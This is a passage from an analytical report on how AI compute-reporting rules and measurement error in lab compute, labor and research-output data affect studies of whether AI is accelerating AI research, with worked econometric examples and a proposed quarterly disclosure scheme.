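California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a report with each new model above the threshold, covering matters such as the model's intended uses. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework and summarize their risk assessments. None of these documents has to state the model's compute.

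A published report doesn't prove that a model crossed the threshold, because labs also publish such reports voluntarily. The law may not require reports for some leading models, since Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP.

SB 53 also requires the large developers to send the state's emergency office a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use. The summaries are confidential, and because they are about risk, they need not include how much staff use the models or what the models contribute to research.

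New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it brought it close to California's law, including the 10^26 threshold. Large developers will have to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The Act doesn't require a public compute figure either.

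### The voluntary American arrangements of 2026

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't use a compute threshold. Instead, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to these models up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026).

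The access comes with nondisclosure terms, so outsiders may not even learn whether a model qualified. The order rules out mandatory licensing, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that a licensing system exists in practice, and describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. If labs feel pressure to cooperate, agencies may be receiving more than the order mentions. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether it collects compute figures.

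On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six of the signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The reported terms don't include publishing compute figures. An auditor with access to a lab's records could check those figures, but only if the standards call for it.

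| Rule | Who reports | Compute figure | When | Recipient | Compute data made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order, 2023 (revoked) | Developers above 10^26; owners of large clusters | Capacity of each cluster | Ongoing; one survey in 2024 | Commerce Department | None |
| US quarterly rule, 2024 (proposal only) | The same | Whether a run or cluster exceeds the threshold; more if asked | Quarterly | Commerce Department | None |
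| EU notification | Developers above 10^25 | Estimate to two significant figures | On reaching or expecting to reach the threshold | European Commission | Model names only |
| EU documentation | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute, time and energy | On request | AI Office | None |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 | None | With each new model; internal-use summary every three months | Public; state emergency office | None |
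| New York RAISE Act | Large developers above 10^26 | None | From January 2027 | Public; state financial regulator | None |
| US testing framework, June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Unknown | Before release | Federal agencies | None |
| US accord, September 2026 | Companies that signed | None in the reported terms | Auditors in place by end of 2026 | Outside auditors | None |

### Which compute counts

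Two developers that do the same work could report different compute totals under different rules. The table compares how three of the rules count compute. A reward model is a separate model that scores attempts during reinforcement learning.

| Compute used for | EU guidelines | Proposed US rule | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Counted | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted |
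| Generating private synthetic data | Counted, including discarded data | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Training a teacher or reward model | Left out | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Left out | Only single runs above 10^26 | Not mentioned |

These choices can determine whether a distilled model crosses the EU threshold. In the earlier example, the student's own training (6 × 10^24 FLOP) is below the threshold, but adding the teacher's forward passes (2 × 10^25) puts the total well above it. The guidelines' general rule is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, so the forward passes probably count, but the teacher's own training doesn't. If the developer never sells the teacher, that training may not appear in any notification.

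A distilled model can still be almost as good as its teacher. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. An attribution study that used the student's reported training compute would credit nearly all of the student's performance to better methods.

The EU guidelines treat everything a developer does after the main pretraining run, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model. Several releases built on the same base could therefore share one running total of compute. This avoids counting the base model's compute twice, but a study would need dated updates to that total to tell how much compute the lab added each year.

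Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should count only pretraining, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute and developers repeat it too often to measure each time. That was reasonable when they wrote it, but reasoning training has since grown a lot. They also consider the exact counting method unimportant for a threshold, because training compute grows about fourfold a year. The method does matter for measuring growth, because if a lab began to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, and this was 25% as much as pretraining, its growth factor for that year would appear to be 1.25 times its true value.

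A developer could also plan a run just under a threshold to avoid the duties above it. Honest error can have the same effect, since a run estimated at 8 × 10^24 FLOP could use 1.04 × 10^25 and still be within the EU's 30% margin of error. Without the figures, outsiders can't check whether runs cluster just below a threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, examines how regulators could verify training compute, including for runs that developers don't declare.

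### What a yes-or-no answer hides

Even if every regulator published which models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the data would be of little use for measuring growth in an attribution study. For example, the two hypothetical labs in the table give the same answers every year.

| Year | Lab A's largest run | Lab B's largest run | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 9.0 × 10^25 | No |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
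| 3 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 4 | 1.9 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

Lab A's largest run grew 64-fold and Lab B's only 1.2-fold. After the second year, neither lab's answer can change unless its runs shrink.

Counting the models above a threshold gives a little more information. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. But the count can rise because runs get larger, more companies train models, or each company releases more of them. They also considered a threshold that moves with the largest run so far, which would cover a median of 14 to 16 models a year. That would keep a regulator's workload steady, but the count would reveal even less about compute growth.

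Even if the rules disclosed exact compute figures for every model, they would miss most research compute. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a $10 million experiment uses about 7 × 10^24 FLOP. A lab could spend $4 billion on 400 such experiments, and none would reach even the EU threshold. Kumar and Manning assumed that training released models would take 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026, but final runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's estimated compute spending in 2024.

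The EU guidelines exclude compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as research that leads to more efficient training. An attribution study needs that compute for g_E. AI agents also now run experiments, and it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies if an agent reads the results and changes the next training run itself.

### Why the rules work this way, and what regulators could publish

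The rules are meant to find models that might be dangerous, and a rough threshold can be enough for that. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training and outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it. The precautions a model needs then depend on other tests. A regulator can require a safety evaluation without knowing how much compute a lab uses for experiments.

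There are also reasons to keep companies' reports confidential. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information it wanted "extremely sensitive", and a lab that expects rivals to see its answers has reason to disclose as little as the law allows. The case for confidentiality is strongest for voluntary schemes, since companies can leave them. A mandatory rule can compel companies to answer, though they may answer more candidly if their reports are confidential. Regulators could still publish totals while keeping individual reports confidential.

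The AI Office could publish the total compute reported in each year's notifications, along with the number of models in each of a few size ranges. But if two labs accounted for nearly all of the compute, each could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. Publishing only a rounded growth rate, a year late, would reduce that risk. California has set a precedent for publishing pooled data by requiring its emergency services office to release an anonymized summary of safety incidents every year from 2027.

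Regulators could also improve the public estimates without revealing any model's compute. The AI Office could compare Epoch AI's estimates with the notified figures and publish the median ratio of estimate to notified figure, along with its spread. If the estimates were typically double the notified figures, analysts could halve them. If the ratio changed from year to year, analysts would know that the estimated growth was also wrong.

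These disclosures would still cover only the compute that the rules count toward models. The 2023 order's cluster reports would have helped establish each lab's total capacity, but no rule has required labs to report how they divide that capacity among uses.

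## How errors in the data bias attribution

When an attribution study takes its weights from budgets, an error in an input's growth shifts the residual by the size of the error times the input's weight. A regression instead estimates the weights from differences between labs or years, so errors in the data distort the weights, often in ways that are harder to detect.

### One lab, two growth rates

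Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold in 2025 by its power method and 3.2-fold by its spending method. The table gives compute and labor a weight of one half each, with assumed growth of 1.5-fold in OpenAI's effective labor and threefold in its research output.

| | Power method | Spending method |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute, as a logarithm | 1.51 | 1.18 |
| Contribution of compute | 0.76 | 0.59 |
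| Contribution of labor | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Growth in research output | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Residual | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| Residual as share of output growth | 13% | 28% |

The residual differs by 0.17 between the two methods, equivalent to an 18% change in research output. The residual that could be attributed to AI is more than twice as large with the spending method. About four fifths of the gap comes from the estimates for the end of 2024, since the two methods nearly agree on 2025.

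Both methods also count the chips that serve customers, and development's share of compute spending fell from about 74% to 50% that year. If development's share of the chips fell by the same proportion, both columns overstate compute's contribution by about 0.20, and the residual was 0.34 or 0.50, depending on the method. This shared error would be slightly larger than the difference between the two methods' results.

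### How random error shrinks an estimated effect

Suppose a researcher has figures for many labs and regresses research output, y, on compute. True compute is z, and output is y = βz + e, where e covers everything else. The researcher sees only x = z + v, where v is a random error unrelated to z and e. The regression coefficient is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Since v has nothing to do with output, the covariance is still β × var(z), but the variance of x now includes the error:

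b = β × var(z) ÷ (var(z) + var(v))

The fraction that multiplies β is the reliability of the data, and the shrinkage is attenuation. It arises because some of the labs with the highest recorded compute have figures that are too high, so their output is lower than expected from those figures. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, calls the tendency of estimates to be too small the "Iron Law of Econometrics". Random error in the outcome makes b less precise but doesn't bias it.

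Epoch AI's capacity estimates for the end of 2025 allow a rough calculation of reliability. A 90% interval of a normal distribution is 3.29 standard deviations wide, so dividing the interval's log width by 3.29 gives the standard deviation of the log error.

| Lab | Median, thousand H100-equivalents | Logarithm of median | Width of 90% interval in logarithms | Standard deviation of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
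| OpenAI | 1,743 | 7.46 | 0.56 | 0.17 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 7.37 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 7.08 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 6.90 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 6.42 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

The logarithms of the medians have a variance of 0.172, and the average error variance is 0.050. If the errors are random, the variance of 0.172 includes the error variance, so the true variance is 0.122 and the reliability is 0.122 ÷ 0.172 = 0.71. A true coefficient of 0.6 would be estimated as 0.42.

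Five labs are too few to justify correcting the estimate by dividing it by 0.71. SpaceXAI is both the smallest lab and the best measured. Without it, the variance of the medians falls to 0.066 and the average error variance rises to 0.062, so the reliability is only 0.07. *Measured or Real?* (2026), a paper on noisy measurements of AI models, advises researchers to correct for noise only when reliability is clearly above zero, and otherwise to report that they chose not to. That advice seems right here too.

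### When the data are best guesses

The attenuation formula assumes that a recorded figure is the true value plus noise. Many figures on labs are analysts' best guesses, which can have a different kind of error. Suppose an analyst doesn't know what share of its parent company's compute each of several labs gets, and assigns them all the average share. These guesses vary less than the true shares, because they are too low for labs with large shares and too high for labs with small ones.

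*Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) studies data that are optimal predictions of the true values. Such errors bias a regression coefficient toward zero when they are in the outcome, but not when they are in the input. If Epoch AI's medians were optimal predictions, the true variance would be 0.172 + 0.050 = 0.222, and a regression would correctly estimate the coefficient as 0.6. Dividing that by 0.71 would wrongly raise it to 0.85.

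The capacity estimates probably fall somewhere between pure noise and optimal guesses, because they mix rounded disclosures with guesses about shares. Estimates of training compute don't fit either case well. Anthropic has said that public estimates have typically been too high, which implies errors in one direction, and neither case would produce those. Hyslop and Imbens show in the working-paper version that coefficients can be too high as well as too low, depending on what the people who supplied the figures knew and how their errors were related, so an analyst can't call an estimate conservative just because the data are poor.

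### Why growth rates are worse than levels

Most attribution studies use growth because it removes permanent differences between labs, such as better management. But it can also remove most of the information about compute. A lab with a lot of compute one year usually has a lot the next, so growth rates vary less than levels, while the errors from both years remain. Griliches and Hausman, in *Errors in Variables in Panel Data*, derived the reliability of a one-year change:

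reliability of growth = var(z)(1 − ρ) ÷ [var(z)(1 − ρ) + var(v)(1 − r)]

Here ρ is the correlation between true values in successive years, and r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose levels have a reliability of 0.7 and ρ is 0.9. The reliability of growth is then 0.19 if the errors are independent (r = 0) and 0.7 if they are as persistent as compute (r = 0.9).

*The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data* (1989) compared people's survey answers with payroll tax records and found the answers less reliable for changes in earnings than for earnings themselves. Reliability fell from 0.82 to 0.65 for men and from 0.92 to 0.81 for women.

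The problem looks more severe for AI labs. The log growth rates of the five labs' compute in 2025 have a variance of 0.054. If the errors at the end of 2024 and the end of 2025 were independent, errors alone would produce a variance of 0.132. Under the random-error model, the published growth rates can contain real differences between labs only if the two years' errors have a correlation above about 0.6.

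If OpenAI's power figures cover whole buildings and not just computing equipment, the estimates for both years are too high by a similar factor, so the error mostly cancels when calculating growth. Errors in Anthropic's estimates are less likely to cancel, because Epoch AI based its 2024 estimate on spending and its 2025 estimate on power.

Measuring growth over longer intervals reduces the bias, because true growth accumulates while the error still comes from only two dates. Comparing intervals can also show how large the error is. Suppose a regression gives a coefficient of 0.20 on one-year growth and 0.45 on two-year growth, and the variance of measured compute growth is 0.3 over one year and 0.8 over two. Griliches and Hausman's formula then gives an error variance of 0.10 and a true coefficient of 0.60. This method requires errors that are independent from year to year, and more years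 of data than are available for most labs.

Detecting a change in growth is harder still, because it requires estimates of the level at three dates. If the errors in those estimates are independent and equal in size, the error in the change in growth is about 2.4 times the error in a single level.

### Errors that spread to other inputs

Measurement error in one input can also bias the coefficient of another input that is measured perfectly. If compute is measured badly and labs with more compute also have more staff, headcount acts as a second indicator of compute. The regression then underestimates the effect of compute and attributes some of it to staff.

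Suppose the true weights are 0.6 for compute and 0.4 for staff, and both inputs vary equally across labs. Suppose also that staff counts are exact and the compute figures have a reliability of 0.7.

| Correlation between compute and staff | Estimated weight of compute | Estimated weight of staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.77 |

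At a correlation of 0.8, the estimates roughly reverse the true weights. By the same calculation, if a lab's logs record agent use exactly, and agent use has a correlation of 0.8 with compute but no effect on research, a regression would still give agent use a coefficient of 0.26. Improving records of AI use without improving records of compute could therefore make AI look more useful than it is.

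In *Biases in Estimates of Air Pollution Impacts*, Kluger, Lobell and Owen (2023) found this pattern in crop data. Pollutants tend to occur together, so a harmless pollutant can appear to reduce yields when another is badly measured. Kluger and colleagues warn that researchers may then wrongly believe the estimate is conservative. When several inputs have errors, there is no general rule for the direction of the bias.

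Leaving out a badly measured input usually biases attribution more than including it, though Kluger and colleagues found exceptions. If the true weights are 0.4 for staff and 0.6 for experimental compute, and compute rises 2% for each 1% rise in staff, a regression on staff alone gives staff a weight of 0.4 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.6. Growth accounting with fixed weights would instead put compute's contribution in the residual. Including a poor measure of compute removes only part of the bias, and *Poorly Measured Confounders* (2023) shows that a noisy control often removes little of it. The paper recommends using the control as the outcome instead, which for labs means testing whether agent use predicts compute. If it does, an apparent effect of agents may be an effect of compute.

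Economists have the same problem when they measure factories' capital. *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2016) reports simulations in which a 40% error in capital halved its estimated coefficient. The output growth that capital no longer explained was counted in the productivity residual. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker link this result to a long dispute over whether East Asia's rapid growth between about 1960 and 1990 came from investment or from higher productivity. Two standard measures of capital in US manufacturing differ by 15% to 20%, and Epoch AI's two estimates of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024 differ by about a third.

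### Errors that change over time

Many series have only one figure a year, and analysts fill the gaps by interpolation. Suppose a lab's compute doubles in one year and grows eightfold in the next, but the analyst has figures only for the start and end of the two-year period. Interpolation gives fourfold growth in both years. If compute has a weight of one half, the residual is 0.35 too low in the first year and 0.35 too high in the second. An analyst could mistake this increase for AI beginning to speed up research.

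Estimates of Anthropic's spending could be wrong by that much. Epoch AI calculates that if spending grew smoothly between the totals reported in the press for 2024 and 2025, the company was spending at a rate of $4 billion a year at the end of 2024, but other plausible growth curves give rates from $2.5 billion to $5 billion. Using the top of that range instead of the bottom doubles measured growth in 2024 and halves it in 2025.

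Researchers need to know the timing of changes to work out what caused a particular one. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a break in the capability index in April 2024 and a 40% acceleration that October in a separate measure from METR, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. OpenAI's power disclosures give one figure for the end of each year, so researchers can't tell from them whether its compute growth changed before either date.

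A constant percentage error doesn't affect growth rates, but an error that changes over time biases them. Reinforcement learning may have introduced such a change, since Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning was for a time growing much faster than compute for pretraining.

Suppose a lab's pretraining compute quadruples every year, while its reinforcement learning compute rises from 1% of pretraining to 10% and then to 100%. Total training compute grows 4.4-fold in the first year and 7.3-fold in the second. An analyst who counts only pretraining records fourfold growth in both years. If algorithmic efficiency actually triples each year, the analyst will estimate that it grew 3.3-fold and then 5.5-fold, an apparent acceleration that comes entirely from the uncounted reinforcement learning compute.

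Other errors that change over time can hide AI's contribution. A rising share price, for example, makes the wage bill grow faster than effective labor. If outside estimates of training compute became more exaggerated as labs disclosed less, they would overstate compute growth and make the contribution of better methods look too small.

### Can labor replace compute?

The definition of compute can reverse a study's conclusion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines whether more research labor, including AI labor, can make up for a shortage of chips. It estimates the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which labs raise their ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

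Compute and labor are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them, σ, is above 1, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. They are complements if σ is below 1, and labs need them in fixed proportions if σ is zero. The accounting equation's constant weights correspond to a σ of 1. Suppose AI triples a lab's effective labor while its compute stays the same, and the two inputs start with equal weights. Research effort then grows 1.9-fold if σ is 2.58, 1.7-fold if σ is 1, and not at all if σ is zero.

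Whitfill and Wu assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated σ at 2.58 with compute measured in operations. They then measured compute as the number of near-frontier experiments a lab could run, dividing its research compute by the compute needed to train its models. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

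Both results follow from the same price trends. An operation became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more operations per employee, which looks like substitution. But frontier models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive relative to wages.

The data can't show which definition is better, because Whitfill and Wu had no separate series for research compute. According to a press report, OpenAI's research compute cost a third as much as its training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every lab and year. This assumes that the number of frontier experiments a lab can run is constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

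In the second regression, training compute appears on both sides of the equation. Subtracting it from both sides leaves a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute, so the estimate of σ contains no independent information about research compute. The duplication also helps explain why the regression appears to fit so well, with an R² (the share of variation it accounts for) of 0.98.

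The first estimate also depends on assuming a fixed ratio of research to training compute. If the true ratio rose 1% whenever relative wages rose 1%, σ would be 3.58. If it fell 2% for the same rise in wages, σ would be 0.58, and the inputs would be complements under both definitions. The other data were also rough. Headcounts covered whole companies, some wages came from job postings and visa data, and Whitfill and Wu reused the previous year's training compute for years without a major model.

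Their robustness checks vary more than the headline contrast suggests. Standard errors are in parentheses.

| Version | σ with compute in operations | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

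Whitfill and Wu call the results qualitatively similar, but changing the price calculation moves the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below it. The evidence that labor can replace compute is therefore weak, even under the definition that favors it. Later theory still depends on whether it can. Cunningham and colleagues cite the study when they discuss experimental compute as a possible bottleneck, while *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves that bottleneck out of its model.

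### Algorithmic progress is a residual too

Attribution studies divide research output among its causes, but they measure that output as the capability gain left after subtracting the contribution of compute. Ho and colleagues model capability as k × ln(training compute) + b, where k is the gain from scale and b is the quality of methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, efficiency grows by a factor of exp(Δb ÷ k). Their central values are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for Δb, which give a factor of about 6.

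Frontier capability rose 0.55 units a year, so about 0.25 came from compute. At that k, training compute must have grown about 4.5-fold a year. If compute grew only threefold a year, efficiency grew almost ninefold. Any overstatement of compute growth lowers measured efficiency growth by the same factor.

Errors in k have an even larger effect. If k were 10% lower and compute growth were unchanged, efficiency growth would rise from 6x to more than 8x per year. Random error in training compute lowers k, which makes algorithmic progress look faster.

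Estimating k from models of all ages creates the opposite bias. Newer models have both more compute and better methods, so this approach attributes gains from the methods to compute. Ho and colleagues tried it and got a k of 0.22 and efficiency growth of only 2.7 times a year. Their preferred estimate, from the Llama families, avoids this bias but uses only four models in each of three families.

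Ho and colleagues also regressed capability on compute and release date together. They estimated that efficiency grew about 20-fold a year, which implies a k of only about 0.12. Compute estimates contain errors, while release dates are exact, and the two rise together. The regression would therefore tend to attribute some of compute's effect to release date. They stress how hard it is to separate two trends that move together, and measurement error would make it harder.

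Even with perfect compute data, the measured rate of progress would depend on which models the analyst chooses as a baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) considers a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. They are always about twice as efficient as dense transformers, so measured progress against that baseline is zero, but their advantage over LSTMs, an older type of language model, grows exponentially as they get larger.

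### What statistical remedies can do

If one input has random error, Hausman shows how to put bounds on its true coefficient. The ordinary regression gives a figure that is too low, and swapping the input and the outcome gives one that is too high. The lower figure divided by the higher one is R², so an estimate of 0.42 has an upper bound of 0.47 if R² is 0.9, and 1.4 if R² is 0.3. These bounds fail if the error is correlated with anything else that affects output. A high R² is also easy to get in AI data, because compute, staff and capability all rise over time, so narrow bounds could give false confidence.

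An instrument is a variable that moves with a lab's true compute but is unrelated to the error in measured compute and to other causes of research output. Collard-Wexler and De Loecker use the previous year's investment as an instrument for capital, since companies record purchases more accurately than the value of everything they own. Deliveries of newly rented chips could serve as an instrument for labs' compute. So could the overheating problem that delayed many of Nvidia's GB200 racks in early 2025, since it limited compute for reasons unrelated to the quality of any lab's research. With so few labs, though, either instrument might predict compute too weakly to be useful.

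Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument for relative prices. On a standard test of instrument strength, wages scored 125 in their first model but 9.9 in the second, just under the usual minimum of 10. The two models' estimates were 2.77 and 0.13, so they still contradicted each other. According to Hyslop and Imbens, instruments can introduce bias when the data are best guesses.

Using several noisy measures of the same quantity may be the most practical remedy. *Errors of Measurement in Output Deflators* (Lichtenberg and Griliches, 1986) used two independent measures of price change to estimate the error in each. The method works because measures with independent errors move together only insofar as both track the true value. If power-based and spending-based estimates of compute had variances of 0.20 and 0.25 across labs and a covariance of 0.15, their reliabilities (covariance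 divided by variance) would be 0.75 and 0.60.

Averaging measures also helps. Two measures that each have a reliability of 0.7 have a combined reliability of 0.82 if their errors are independent, but only 0.76 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. Estimates of lab compute often rely on the same guesses, which makes their errors correlated. For example, two measures of DeepMind's capacity that assume the same share of Google's chips would agree even if that share were wrong.

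*Powerful t tests in the presence of nonclassical measurement error* (2023) offers a way to combine two measures whose errors depend on each other or on the true value. The method tests whether an effect exists but does not estimate the effect's size, which attribution requires.

Simulations like those behind Epoch AI's capacity estimates can at least show how much the known errors matter. Whitfill and Wu report a simulated standard error of 0.66 for their first estimate of σ, nearly twice the conventional standard error.

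Suppose that OpenAI's research output grew by a factor of 3 to 10 in 2025 and its labor by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, both as 90% intervals, and that compute growth follows Epoch AI's power-based intervals. With weights of one half and independent errors, the residual is about 0.71, with a 90% interval of 0.08 to 1.35, so it could be almost none of the growth or most of it. Nearly 90% of the variance comes from research output, so exact chip counts alone would barely narrow the range. Simulation can't correct errors that all the estimates share, such as counting serving compute as research.

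## What labs would have to disclose

Research output is more uncertain than the inputs, so a useful disclosure has to cover both, over a period long enough to show a change of pace. Labs already hold much of the data. For its assessment of Anthropic, METR saw figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning, training compute by area and the scores of internal models, according to a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

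### The smallest useful report

Six figures a quarter would cover the accounting equation. Compute is in H100-equivalent hours.

| Figure | Definition | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental compute | Experiments, synthetic data, and failed or unreleased runs | Did more experiments drive progress? |
| Final-run compute | Runs behind released models, with pretraining and reinforcement learning separate | Did models improve because runs got larger? |
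| Serving compute | Use by customers, with cloud partners' chips listed separately | How much of the fleet's growth was unavailable for research? |
| Internal model use | Models run for research staff, with monitoring listed separately | How much AI labor went into research? |
| Research staff by level | Average full-time equivalents, in three or four levels of seniority | Did more people, or more senior people, drive progress? |
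| Research output | Compute the newest training recipe needs to match a fixed reference model | How fast did methods improve? |

To measure output, a lab would keep one old model as a reference and a private test that never changes. If the reference model took 10^24 FLOP to train and the newest training recipe reaches the same score with 2 × 10^23, methods have become five times as efficient. Some improvements appear only in larger models, so the lab should adopt a larger reference model every year or two and report efficiency against both the old and new references for a few quarters.

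A lab that claims to be moving "twice as fast" also has to specify what it is measuring, such as overall progress or efficiency. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that doubling the pace of overall progress through better methods alone would require efficiency to grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

Labs will need to revise some figures. A lab can't know during a run whether it will release the resulting model, so it would record the run as experimental and move it to final-run compute if it releases the model. It should mark figures for the latest four quarters as provisional and keep every published version. When it changes a definition, it should publish figures under both the old and new definitions for at least four quarters.

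A lab that wants to hide absolute amounts could set its total compute in the first quarter to 100 and report all four compute figures on that scale. The first report might give 45 for experiments, 5 for final runs, 40 for serving and 10 for internal use. Readers could then calculate growth rates and shares. If the lab instead set each of the four figures to 100 in the first quarter, readers couldn't tell whether internal use took 1% of the lab's compute or half of it.

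### How much data it takes to detect a speed-up

Suppose a lab's progress without AI is steady, and AI's help raises the pace from a known date. An analyst subtracts the weighted inputs from output, fits one line to the n quarters before that date and another to the n quarters after, and compares the slopes. Let r be the random error in each quarter's figure, as a fraction of a year's ordinary progress. A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a speed-up of

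2.8 × √2 × 4r × √(12 ÷ (n(n² − 1)))

The last square root converts the error in single quarters into the error in a slope, the 4 converts quarters to years, and the √2 appears because there are two slopes. The table gives the number of quarters needed on each side of the change.

| Error in each quarter's figure | 10% speed-up | 30% speed-up | 100% speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of a year's progress | 10 | 5 | 3 |
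| 15% | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 30% | 31 | 15 | 7 |

Good internal records might achieve the precision in the first row. With weights of 0.6 on experimental compute and 0.4 on staff, errors of 4% in output, 5% in experimental compute and 5% in staff combine to √(0.04² + 0.03² + 0.02²) = 0.054, or 5% of a year's progress if efficiency triples every year. The precision in the second row is close to that of the public capability index. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an interval of 151.54 to 158.38. If that is a 90% interval, the standard deviation is about 2.1 points, or 15% of a year's progress at 14 points a year.

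Labs would need to reconstruct their figures back to 2023 or 2024, because the baseline quarters have to predate any substantial help from AI. A series that began in 2027 could show only later changes in pace.

Real progress is also uneven, because discoveries come at irregular intervals. Suppose quarterly progress varies at random with a standard deviation of half its average. Even with perfect measurement, an analyst would need 4 quarters of data on each side of the change to detect a doubling in pace, 44 to detect a 30% speed-up and 393, almost a century, to detect a 10% one. Pooling five labs would cut the 44 to 9 if AI sped them all up equally and their random variations were independent. But no study that relies on trends alone could realistically detect a 10% speed-up.

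METR estimates that Anthropic's progress sped up 1.9-fold. That effect is large enough to detect, but according to Bot Mutiny the estimate still varied from 1.1 to 2.9 with the choice of analysis. Mowshowitz notes that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is a good reason for the output figure to cover unreleased work. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) found that the same data also fit a single jump with the Mythos models followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Quarterly measurements would help distinguish a jump from a lasting change of pace.

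### The published loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published one long data series that bears on research output. Both series track pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, where lower is better. In November, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, all measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

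The acceleration is 4 to 10 times, depending on how METR fits the trend, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). Neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's own shows a break at that time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens, which can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes. Anthropic's Kaplan similarly wrote that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased capability with almost no effect on loss.

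Loss alone is therefore an incomplete measure of research output. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that among open reasoning models with the same loss, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true at leading labs, a study that used only loss would miss about half of their progress.

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on December 4, but nobody can compare its level with OpenAI's. The labs used different test texts, and some text is easier to predict. They also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if two equally good models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage, but one splits it into 1,300 tokens and the other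 into 1,700, their losses per token are 0.69 and 0.53.

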